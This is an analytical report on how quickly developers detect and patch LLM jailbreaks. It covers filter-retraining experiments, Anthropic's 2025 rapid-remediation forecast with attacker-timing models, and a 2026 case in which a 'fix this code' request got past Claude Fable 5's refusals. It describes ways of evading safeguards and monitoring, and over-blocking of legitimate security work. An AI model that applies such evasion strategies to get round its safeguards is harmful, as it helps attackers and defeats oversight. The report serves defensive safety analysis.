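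Piet and colleagues found signs that retraining a detector on bad labels can be worse than not retraining it. With only a week of human labels to start from and 1 percent false positives allowed, their detector caught 98.0 percent of jailbreaks if it was never retrained and 96.3 percent if it was retrained on its own labels every two months.

The slow change is partly due to how the dataset was built. The 3,000 or so prompts from JailbreakChat contain only 76 different jailbreak texts, so each appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request inserted each time. Once the detector has trained on one copy, it only has to recognise nearly the same text in the next. Some of the gain therefore shows only that a patch stops a known prompt when someone reuses it, which is easier than stopping a whole family of related jailbreaks.

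Monthly retraining may also be much less useful against a single attacker than the table suggests, because a detector can catch nearly all the jailbreaks in circulation and still miss a particular one for weeks. If each patch adds seven hours of work to the attacker's 60-day project, eight weekly patches add 7 working days and deter 11 percent of those who would have finished. One patch after a month adds less than a day and deters about 1.5 percent.

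### Whether a patch stops the next family

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested a filter on new types of jailbreak by leaving each of five types out of its training in turn. The filter missed between 0 and 8 percent of the omitted type, compared with 1.7 percent of jailbreaks when it was trained on every type. It did worst on prompts that gave the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, which were the least like the others.

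Those results are encouraging, but three of the five types belonged to one broader group, so the filter had trained on jailbreaks closely related to those three. Software also assigned many of the type labels and was right just over 80 percent of the time, so some examples of the "unseen" type may have stayed in the training data.

Piet and colleagues got a very different result with computer-optimised attacks, some of which end in strings of near-nonsense. The only jailbreaks in their retrained detector's training data were written by people. It caught 10 percent of the successful attacks made with one optimisation method and 14 percent of those made with another. A retrained detector's success against the next family of jailbreaks thus seems to depend on how much that family resembles earlier ones, which the developer cannot know in advance.

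The best evidence from a real product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrained its filter six times between April and June 2026, each time against a new threat that had got past it. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques and three were harmful subjects that the filter did not cover. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of harmful prompts the filter caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

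| Threat, in order of patching | Original filter | Just before its own patch | Just after | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
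| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Patches for other threats helped only a little. Five of them together raised the score on mathematical symbols by about 11 points, and the patch for mathematical symbols added another 28. Patches helped more against other attacks in the same family. The one for classical Chinese raised the score on a published attack of that kind, which Sangfor had not used in training, from 74.8 to 94.0.

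Sangfor chose these threats because they had got past the filter in use at the time, so any new family that an earlier patch stopped entirely would not be on the list. The table therefore probably understates how often patches protect against later attacks, but it shows that some new families get through.

The last column relates to catastrophic forgetting, in which retraining a filter on new examples makes it worse at recognising old ones. Sangfor avoided this by starting again from the same base model each time and training on the examples it had kept from every earlier round. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a different method, which keeps updating the existing filter, changed the filter's score on familiar prompts by only 0.4 percent in either direction. But when Ming and colleagues tried that method on Sangfor's threats, it never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because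 its test for unusual prompts did not flag them.

Keeping all the old data for retraining takes more resources as the data grows. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about, it caught 97.8 percent of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the version they had never retrained.

### When the attacker responds to the patch

The experiments so far used attacks that did not change in response to the new filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer makes its patches might design jailbreaks with that process in mind. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it.

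Fixed tests can badly overstate a filter's strength. According to *DARWIN* (2026), well-known filters are trained on fixed datasets and stay unchanged after release. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, Llama Guard 3, in front of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The filter cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26 to 3 percent. But the success rate of an automated attacker that kept revising its prompts barely changed, from 98.0 percent without the filter to 97.9 percent with it.

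Le and colleagues' own defence adds rules to the protected model's instructions instead of retraining a filter. After each successful attack, a language model writes a rule about what went wrong, and the system includes relevant rules in later conversations. Against an adaptive attacker, 23.4 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence. The rate fell to 13.4 percent with rules from only the first 100 harmful tasks, and to 9.4 percent when the system kept adding rules. Most of the improvement therefore held up against the attacker's adaptation even without further updates.

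The defence also made attacks slower. On 100 harmful tasks, another adaptive attacker succeeded on 98 against the unprotected model, after a median of 3 rounds of revision. Against the defence it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5 rounds. Both figures depend on the limit Le and colleagues put on the number of attempts, and a determined person could keep going longer.

How well a patch holds also varies with the kind of attack. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and reports how its final version performed against attackers who adapted to it. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3 to 8.3 percent, but attacks on the agent's specifications fell only from 53.3 to 43.3 percent. These attackers, too, had only three rounds to refine each attack.

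These results suggest that patches keep part of their effect against attackers who respond to them. They do not show how effective patching would be over several months, as people look for new families of jailbreaks and share what they find. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may work less well on attacks that differ substantially from earlier ones.

Continual updating can also turn mistakes about honest users into new blocking rules. Some legitimate tasks in Le and colleagues' tests included a step that looked harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The system judged these tasks harmful and wrote rules that blocked similar ones. An attacker might cause such errors deliberately by sending jailbreaks disguised as ordinary work. Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat before retraining, partly to keep anyone from corrupting the training data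 this way.

### Before the patch begins

Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when its staff did the work by hand. The system completed 14 of the 15 updates the company needed in two months, and failed twice on an attack in a language for which it could not write good training data. Daily patching, as in the example safety case, is therefore plausible for a small filter. But the 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff have a threat to confirm, and exclude the review before release. A larger developer's patch, such as the one Anthropic made after a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, may need more testing because it affects far more users.

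None of the experiments measures how long a developer takes to discover a jailbreak that nobody has reported. Peng and colleagues assume that later analysis can identify successful jailbreaks, and their benchmark begins with known examples. Piet and colleagues date each JailbreakChat jailbreak's first appearance to the day its votes peaked. Their data therefore leave out the time when only a few people knew of it, which may be when an attacker does most of his work.

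The defence in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) can update itself weekly or monthly from public collections of jailbreaks, which it selects partly by popularity. It also learns from its own traffic, which is the only way it could find a jailbreak that one person had kept private.

Such a person also leaves few examples. Sangfor's automatic search for new harmful subjects alerts staff only when it has found at least 30 similar conversations. If an attacker used the service three times a day and the search recognised every conversation, he could work for ten days before staff were alerted. If he spread his requests over several subjects, he might never trigger an alert.

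Piet and colleagues built a second detector that needs only one example. It takes a prompt that drew a harmful answer and replaces the harmful request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers show at least five kinds of harm, the prompt probably contains a universal jailbreak. This method caught 51 and 79 percent of the successful optimised attacks, compared with 10 and 14 percent for the retrained detector. But it flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, far too many for staff to review on a large service.

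## Anthropic's 2025 argument that jailbreaks would be fixed fast enough

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that serious jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it would fix them quickly enough to keep the risk low. It did not claim that its filters would stop every jailbreak. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the set of protections the company had promised for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could do this, so it applied the protections as a precaution, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The new filters at first covered only biological weapons.

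### What Anthropic had to show

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set seven criteria for these protections. One of them, rapid remediation, required Anthropic to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks and other weaknesses "promptly enough" that the system as a whole would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy gives no number of days, because the speed required depends on how long an attacker needs. According to a footnote, the pass mark for red-teaming depends partly on how quickly the company can respond to jailbreaks, so a developer that fixes them quickly can justify weaker filters.

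Anthropic cites two parts of its safeguards report as evidence that it met the criterion, a list of its options for responding to a jailbreak and a description of tests of retraining. Both cover only what happens after the company learns of a jailbreak. The criterion also requires the company to find the jailbreak, and Anthropic describes several ways of doing so but doesn't estimate how long they take.

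In Anthropic's argument, the attacker has a basic technical education and needs dozens of answers over "weeks if not months". Anthropic reached this view after consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of experts. This attacker would need what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, which leaves the answers almost as detailed and accurate as they would be without safeguards.

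Anthropic did not try to calculate the risk of catastrophe, because it saw no solid real-world statistics to base a figure on. It interpreted its own standard as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Its forecast of how often a jailbreak would be available is one of the few numbers in the argument that outsiders can test.

### How long a fix takes

Anthropic tested the published method of retraining a filter on imitations of known jailbreaks. It split about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming exercise by date. After it trained a filter on variants of the earlier half, the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

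If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need on average 189 attempts per answer instead of 9, or about 9,400 attempts for 50 answers. But a low average success rate doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. If the later half held 8,000 prompts, a 0.53 percent success rate would still mean about 42 successes. These would be of little use if they were scattered accidents, but if they all used one method, that method might work every time. The two halves also came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than an outsider's new attack would. Anthropic acknowledges that retraining works less well against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

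Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness might need new kinds of defence, which would take weeks to months. The companion report on activating the protections gives a looser target of "days to weeks" for reinforcing the classifiers.

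The retrained filter also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of difficult biology questions called GPQA-bio, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, an increase of about a fifth. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce this by adding harmless biology questions to the training data. If it couldn't, and each fix raised the rate by another fifth, five fixes would take it from 17.9 to about 45 percent.

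Anthropic also had evidence that its filters were hard to get past. In a public challenge about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average, even though an automatic grader told them how good each answer was, which a real attacker would not have. However, the filters that Anthropic put into production were smaller, and it wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that the production system might be less robust. In an automated test, the release version blocked 98.3 percent of a set of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1 percent for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

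### What one day in five or ten requires

Based on this evidence, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if anyone can readily find it by searching online for terms like "jailbreak".

The forecast combines the time a jailbreak stays open with the time until the next one. If each jailbreak lasts *d* days on average, and the next appears an average of *m* days after the fix, the share of days on which one is available is

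*d* / (*d* + *m*)

| Days each jailbreak lasts | Days from the fix to the next jailbreak | Share of days open | New jailbreaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 73 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 37 |
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 3.7 |

The forecast allows a new public jailbreak every week or two if fixes take one day, but only four to seven a year if they take ten. If fixes took three weeks, which the companion report's target permits, the gaps between jailbreaks would have to be 84 to 189 days.

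*d* must include the time before Anthropic notices the jailbreak. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak four days after someone posts it on a forum and takes another six days to fix it, *d* is 10. Speed matters most when jailbreaks come often. If a new one appears 9 days after each fix, increasing *d* from 1 to 10 raises the share of days when a jailbreak works from 10 to 53 percent.

Anthropic did not say what values of *d* and *m* it had in mind, so it is unclear whether it expected many brief openings or a few long ones. It said that if jailbreaks proved far more common than expected, it would very likely notice and consider more burdensome measures. It listed stronger classifiers and larger bounties among the possibilities but did not promise any of them. It did commit its Responsible Scaling Officer to taking corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could materially weaken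 the argument. That is about as long as the grace period in the example safety case.

### An attacker who saves his questions

An attacker who is locked out on four days in five can do other work on those days, write down his questions and ask them when a jailbreak appears. The lockouts would be a serious obstacle if he needed help every day.

In the hypothetical 60-day project, the attacker has 12 days of access if one day in five is open, and 6 if one in ten is. The attacker in Anthropic's argument needs dozens of harmful answers. Clymer and colleagues assumed that a novice could benefit from at most three a day. Even at that pace, he would get 36 answers in 12 days or 18 in 6, and he could get more by saving his questions for open days.

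Using a jailbreak can be slow, however. In the chemical weapons challenge, even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. If a public jailbreak took as much work, an attacker who used it eight hours a day for 12 days would get at most 32 answers. He also can't ask in advance about problems he doesn't foresee. If an experiment fails two days after the jailbreak is fixed, he has to wait for the next one to ask why.

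How long he waits depends on the pattern of open days as well as their share. If jailbreaks come at regular intervals, a question that arises at a random time waits on average

*m*² / (2(*d* + *m*))

days, because it has a chance of *m*/(*d* + *m*) of arising on a closed day and then waits half a gap on average. With one-day openings and four-day gaps, the average wait is 1.6 days. With ten-day openings and 40-day gaps, it is 16 days, although the model is open 20 percent of the time in both cases. A delay of 16 days would deter 23 percent of attackers whose patience averages 60 days, while a delay of 1.6 days would deter fewer than 3 percent.

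Long openings help an attacker who can finish quickly. Such an attacker might complete a short project in ten consecutive open days but not in one. A forecast that gave the average length of the openings and of the gaps between them would let a reader consider both fast and slow attackers.

Anthropic provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. It acknowledged that someone might make a useful plan with the model in a short time and then carry it out over months without further help. It was not confident about how likely this was, but thought that a person with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. It believed its filters would also reduce the risk from short interactions, but was less sure of this. In its announcement of the protections, Anthropic said they did not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or to keep users from getting single,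 commonly available facts.

Anthropic's own trials give some reason to worry about even brief access to a model without safeguards. In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). All of their plans still contained critical failures, and a plan is much less than a weapon. But the result shows that two days of unrestricted help can greatly improve a novice's planning. Under the forecast, an attacker might get two days of such access out of 10 to 20.

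A jailbroken model may help an attacker much less than an unguarded one. In another trial, Anthropic split 24 novices into three equal groups. One had only the internet, one used a jailbreak that an expert had developed, and one had an unguarded model. The jailbreak group's plans for obtaining a virus were no better than the internet-only group's, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautioned that other jailbreaks might not impair the model as much as this one did.

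### Jailbreaks that nobody publishes

The forecast covers only public jailbreaks. An attacker might instead find or buy a private one, but Anthropic considered both unlikely. To get weeks of help from a jailbreak, he would have to obtain it long before bounty hunters, other red teams or people who post jailbreaks online found it. A seller would have to deal only with buyers who kept the jailbreak secret, even though any of them could claim Anthropic's reward for reporting it. Buying on a black market would also put the attacker at risk of detection.

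The attacker Anthropic considers is a novice, so he is unlikely to do alone what took four skilled people about 50 hours each. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that others will soon find the same jailbreak. Whether they do depends on how many different jailbreaks exist.

Suppose an attacker needs one jailbreak to keep working for a 60-day project, while outsiders find and report one jailbreak a month. Suppose also that all jailbreaks are equally likely to be found next, and that each fix stops only the one reported. If only two jailbreaks exist, outsiders will find the attacker's within two months. If 20 exist, the attacker's has a 90 percent chance of lasting through the project. Anthropic expected fixes to do better because earlier research had shown that defending against one category of jailbreak can also stop entirely new ones. If each fix also stopped half of the remaining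 jailbreaks, the attacker's would have less than a 25 percent chance of lasting two months. Nobody knows how many jailbreaks exist, and well-funded groups may have reasons to save theirs for a stronger model.

Anthropic learns about jailbreaks mainly by paying people to report them. In May 2025 its bounty programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If finding one took 50 hours, the highest payment would be $520 an hour. By February 2026 the maximum had risen to $45,000, or $900 an hour for the same work, and an average of more than 100 people a month had been taking part. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which helps keep their findings private, and use accounts that Anthropic can monitor. The company recognised that the programme would work less well if jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere, and planned to look for such sales.

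Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. By February 2026 these firms had found no universal jailbreaks when they tried to get into private spaces. Anthropic concedes that this could mean that none were there or that the firms had failed to reach the right places.

Neither method can find a jailbreak that one person keeps private. Offline monitoring could, by detecting harmful answers that the filters let through. An October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, listed slower classifiers and the bounty programme as the two ways of detecting a new jailbreak. The safeguards report also included offline monitoring among its defences. But in February 2026, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the monitoring had not been useful enough as a basis for action. That left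 the company more dependent on other people to discover jailbreaks.

Some attackers may be able to get help without a jailbreak by asking questions that seem harmless. Anthropic thought it unlikely that anyone could gain much this way, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. That intention is weak evidence that the classifiers succeed, and Brown and colleagues found that classifiers often miss harmful projects split into innocent questions. In the five biological cases that McPhillips describes, users disguised the purpose of their research, which is closer to this approach than to using a public jailbreak.

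### The record since the forecast

The public record up to February 2026 supports the forecast. Anthropic repeated it that month and reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since launching the new filters in May 2025. It said it had learned of others through bounties and outside red teams, and had fixed all but the most recent, which it was working on.

Nine months without a public jailbreak is fairly strong evidence about how often public jailbreaks appear, but almost no evidence about private ones. If public jailbreaks appeared at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance of seeing none in nine months would be about 5 percent. With 90-day gaps and ten-day fixes, one would be available one day in ten, which is the better end of the forecast. The record therefore suggests that public jailbreaks were available no more than one day in ten, provided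 that Anthropic would have noticed one and fixed it within ten days.

How easily testers find jailbreaks has varied widely since then. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreaks of its latest defence after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. In April, the AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In June, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS attributes the change to new attack methods that have made jailbreaks easier to find.

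These results come from different models and defences, so they do not show how fast any one product became weaker. They also measure how long experts needed, which is not the same as *m*, because the institute's testers work with developers and do not post working jailbreaks on forums. If somebody published a new one six hours after every fix, even one-day fixes would leave the model vulnerable 80 percent of the time. The forecast can hold despite such quick discoveries only if the people capable of them remain few or do not publish them.

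The 2026 results are stronger evidence against the argument about private jailbreaks. Anthropic based that argument partly on how hard its red teams had found it to develop jailbreaks. If a small, skilled group can now develop one in an afternoon, a criminal group with similar skills might be able to as well, and could sell it to a novice. The institute's methods may be hard to copy, but the price of a jailbreak should fall as jailbreaks take less time to develop.

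### What became of the criterion

Anthropic dropped the rapid remediation criterion less than a year after applying it to Opus 4. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the list of seven criteria with a broader requirement for arguments about risk. Anthropic said that lists of specific controls had proved too rigid when planning protections for future models.

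Part of this idea remains in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. Developers whose models could help novices build known kinds of chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require restrictions on what the model does, "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations. Developers should also make a strong argument that these measures are hard to circumvent "reliably, sustainably". A jailbreak that works for only one day could be consistent with this wording, so quick fixes still count toward meeting the recommendation. But the "and/or" would also allow a developer to rely on restrictions alone.

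Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting this recommendation but cannot guarantee it against attackers who continually adapt. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and lists classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, but does not specify how quickly it will fix jailbreaks. The section on rapid response in the February risk report also omits the estimate of 1 to 10 days and says that timing depends on factors such as how widely known the jailbreak is.

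The consequences of failing have changed too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict a model's deployment if it could not show that it met the criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors, for example when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, though it may still choose to pause at other times.

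By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which keeps the wording about quick detection. It also redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons around a model that could replace scarce human experts on a well-funded team. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and could search for its own jailbreaks, so the assumption that outsiders would find them first would be much less safe than it is for a novice. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition leaves out other ways a model could help.

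The biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for eleven months, a kind of failure that the 2025 forecast did not cover. The safeguards report had said that a period in which broken filters let harmful answers through would be somewhat like an open universal jailbreak, "although worse". Any contractor who wanted such answers could have tried on any day during those months, rather than on one day in five or ten. The forecast was about jailbreaks that anyone could find online, so the failure doesn't strictly refute it. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

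The same setting that turned off the filters also turned off the recording of flagged conversations, so monitoring could not reveal the gap. Anthropic later had Claude check every message people sent in that period. After excluding work by Anthropic's own teams and deliberate red-teaming, 62 high-risk conversations remained, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still changed its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely.

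A second incident on these platforms shows that the repair can take up only a small part of the response window. A few contractors obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. That model was exposed for roughly two weeks, until an outsider told the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, less than half a percent of the time the model had been exposed.

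## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In 2025, Anthropic argued that it would fix serious jailbreaks quickly enough to keep a model safely on the market. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards, the US government did not wait for a fix, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations in a security programme called Project Glasswing.

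### From release to suspension

The times below are US Eastern. They come from Anthropic's two accounts of the events and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, night | Amazon describes its findings to government officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
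| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At least five other companies had also called the government. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, but Axios reports only the calls. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

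The order barred foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Boston has an American internet address and probably an American bank card. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans only if it had already collected documents from all of them.

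### "Fix this code"

Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Claude model, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, a manual process that took several steps.

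Moussouris writes that this "is not a guardrail bypass," because defenders need a model that finds a flaw, fixes it and checks the fix. She also thinks the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic made a different argument, that the bypass was real but narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

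The exploit code and Moussouris's test scripts may be the same thing, since one way to test a fix is to repeat the attack. She said the scripts could be developed into proof-of-concept code, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers no uplift, but weaker evidence that the technique gives none. A correction reveals the flaw it corrects, and all the flaws in Amazon's test were already known or planted. Officials had most reason to fear that the same three words would reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic could test this by giving Fable 5 code with such a flaw and asking for a fix, but it doesn't mention such a test in either of its accounts.

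The government has published less. CNAS notes that it attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

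More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, Techzine reports. They argued in an open letter that other models could do the same things. But Moussouris, who signed it, writes that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The signatures are therefore evidence of how much security professionals value these models, but very little evidence about what Amazon found. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, but told CyberScoop that they need a transparent process with clear rules.

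### The wider margin and the new classifier

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Fable 5's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large share |
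| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The blocked requests in the lower two rows are the safety margin. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers unlocks something harmless. The wider margin also gives researchers more harmless behaviour to unlock, so the number of reported jailbreaks could rise even while dangerous ones became rarer. An official who saw only the reports would then get the wrong impression.

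Anthropic places Amazon's technique inside this margin. The request to fix code fits there, but the one exploit demonstration is harder to place there because Anthropic's own list puts exploit writing in the high-risk group. Anthropic's better argument is that Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could produce the same code.

To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99 percent figure, a claim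 Anthropic does not make. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocks reworded versions of the request. In the experiments on retraining filters, variants got through more often than the attacks the filters had been trained on.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Suppose programmers send a million such requests a day and attackers send 100 that use Amazon's technique. A classifier that stops 99 of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags an extra 1 percent of the programmers' requests would divert 10,000 harmless requests a day, about 100 for every attacker's request it stops.

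All flagged requests, legitimate or not, go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit in Anthropic's test. If Anthropic was right about the severity of the bypass, the fix barely hinders an attacker who uses the bypass on flaws like Amazon's. The fix helps only with flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, and Anthropic has published no test of that case.

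Moussouris had predicted that a repair would slow defenders down, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she writes that this is "exactly what happened". She argues that organisations that cannot get Mythos are left with a weaker model whenever a defensive request trips the filter. Resilient Cyber reports a similar first-hand experience, in which the system switched to Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 was asked for recent research on jailbreaks.

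*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI later searched for universal jailbreaks, found none for Fable 5, and put the cost of finding one by that method above $14,200. The search would not have covered a narrow technique like Amazon's.

### Eighteen days, but not eighteen days of patching

Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready. The order was lifted after 18 days, which included time spent building the patch, arguing over the evidence, running the government's tests and negotiating new commitments. Among other things, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks.

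In 2025 the company had expected to fix most jailbreaks in 1 to 10 days. If it did so here, 8 to 17 of the 18 days were spent on something other than the patch. The return of Mythos 5 to some organisations on 26 June also suggests that the patch was not the only condition for restoring access. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so officials must have been willing to rely partly on knowing who the users were.

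A safety case needs to separate the time to build a patch, which determines how long a jailbreak stays usable if the model remains online, from the time to satisfy the government, which determines how long customers go without the product. Amazon's technique was usable on Fable 5 for less than four days, from the release until the model went offline on the evening of 12 June, regardless of how long the patch took.

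### Withdrawing a product before the facts are settled

The example safety case relies on the developer to restrict access if the forecast risk passes a threshold and milder measures are not enough. On 12 June, Anthropic shut out every user within five hours of receiving the order, which shows that restricting access is technically easy. It does not show that a developer would do so voluntarily. Anthropic had refused that morning because it did not believe the risk had risen. A safety case that relies on withdrawal should therefore specify who decides and on what evidence.

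Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and said that applying this standard across the industry would stop all new releases. The suspension also took the model away from defenders, including Glasswing partners, while attackers could continue with other products. Moussouris writes that Chinese users kept working with GPT-5.5.

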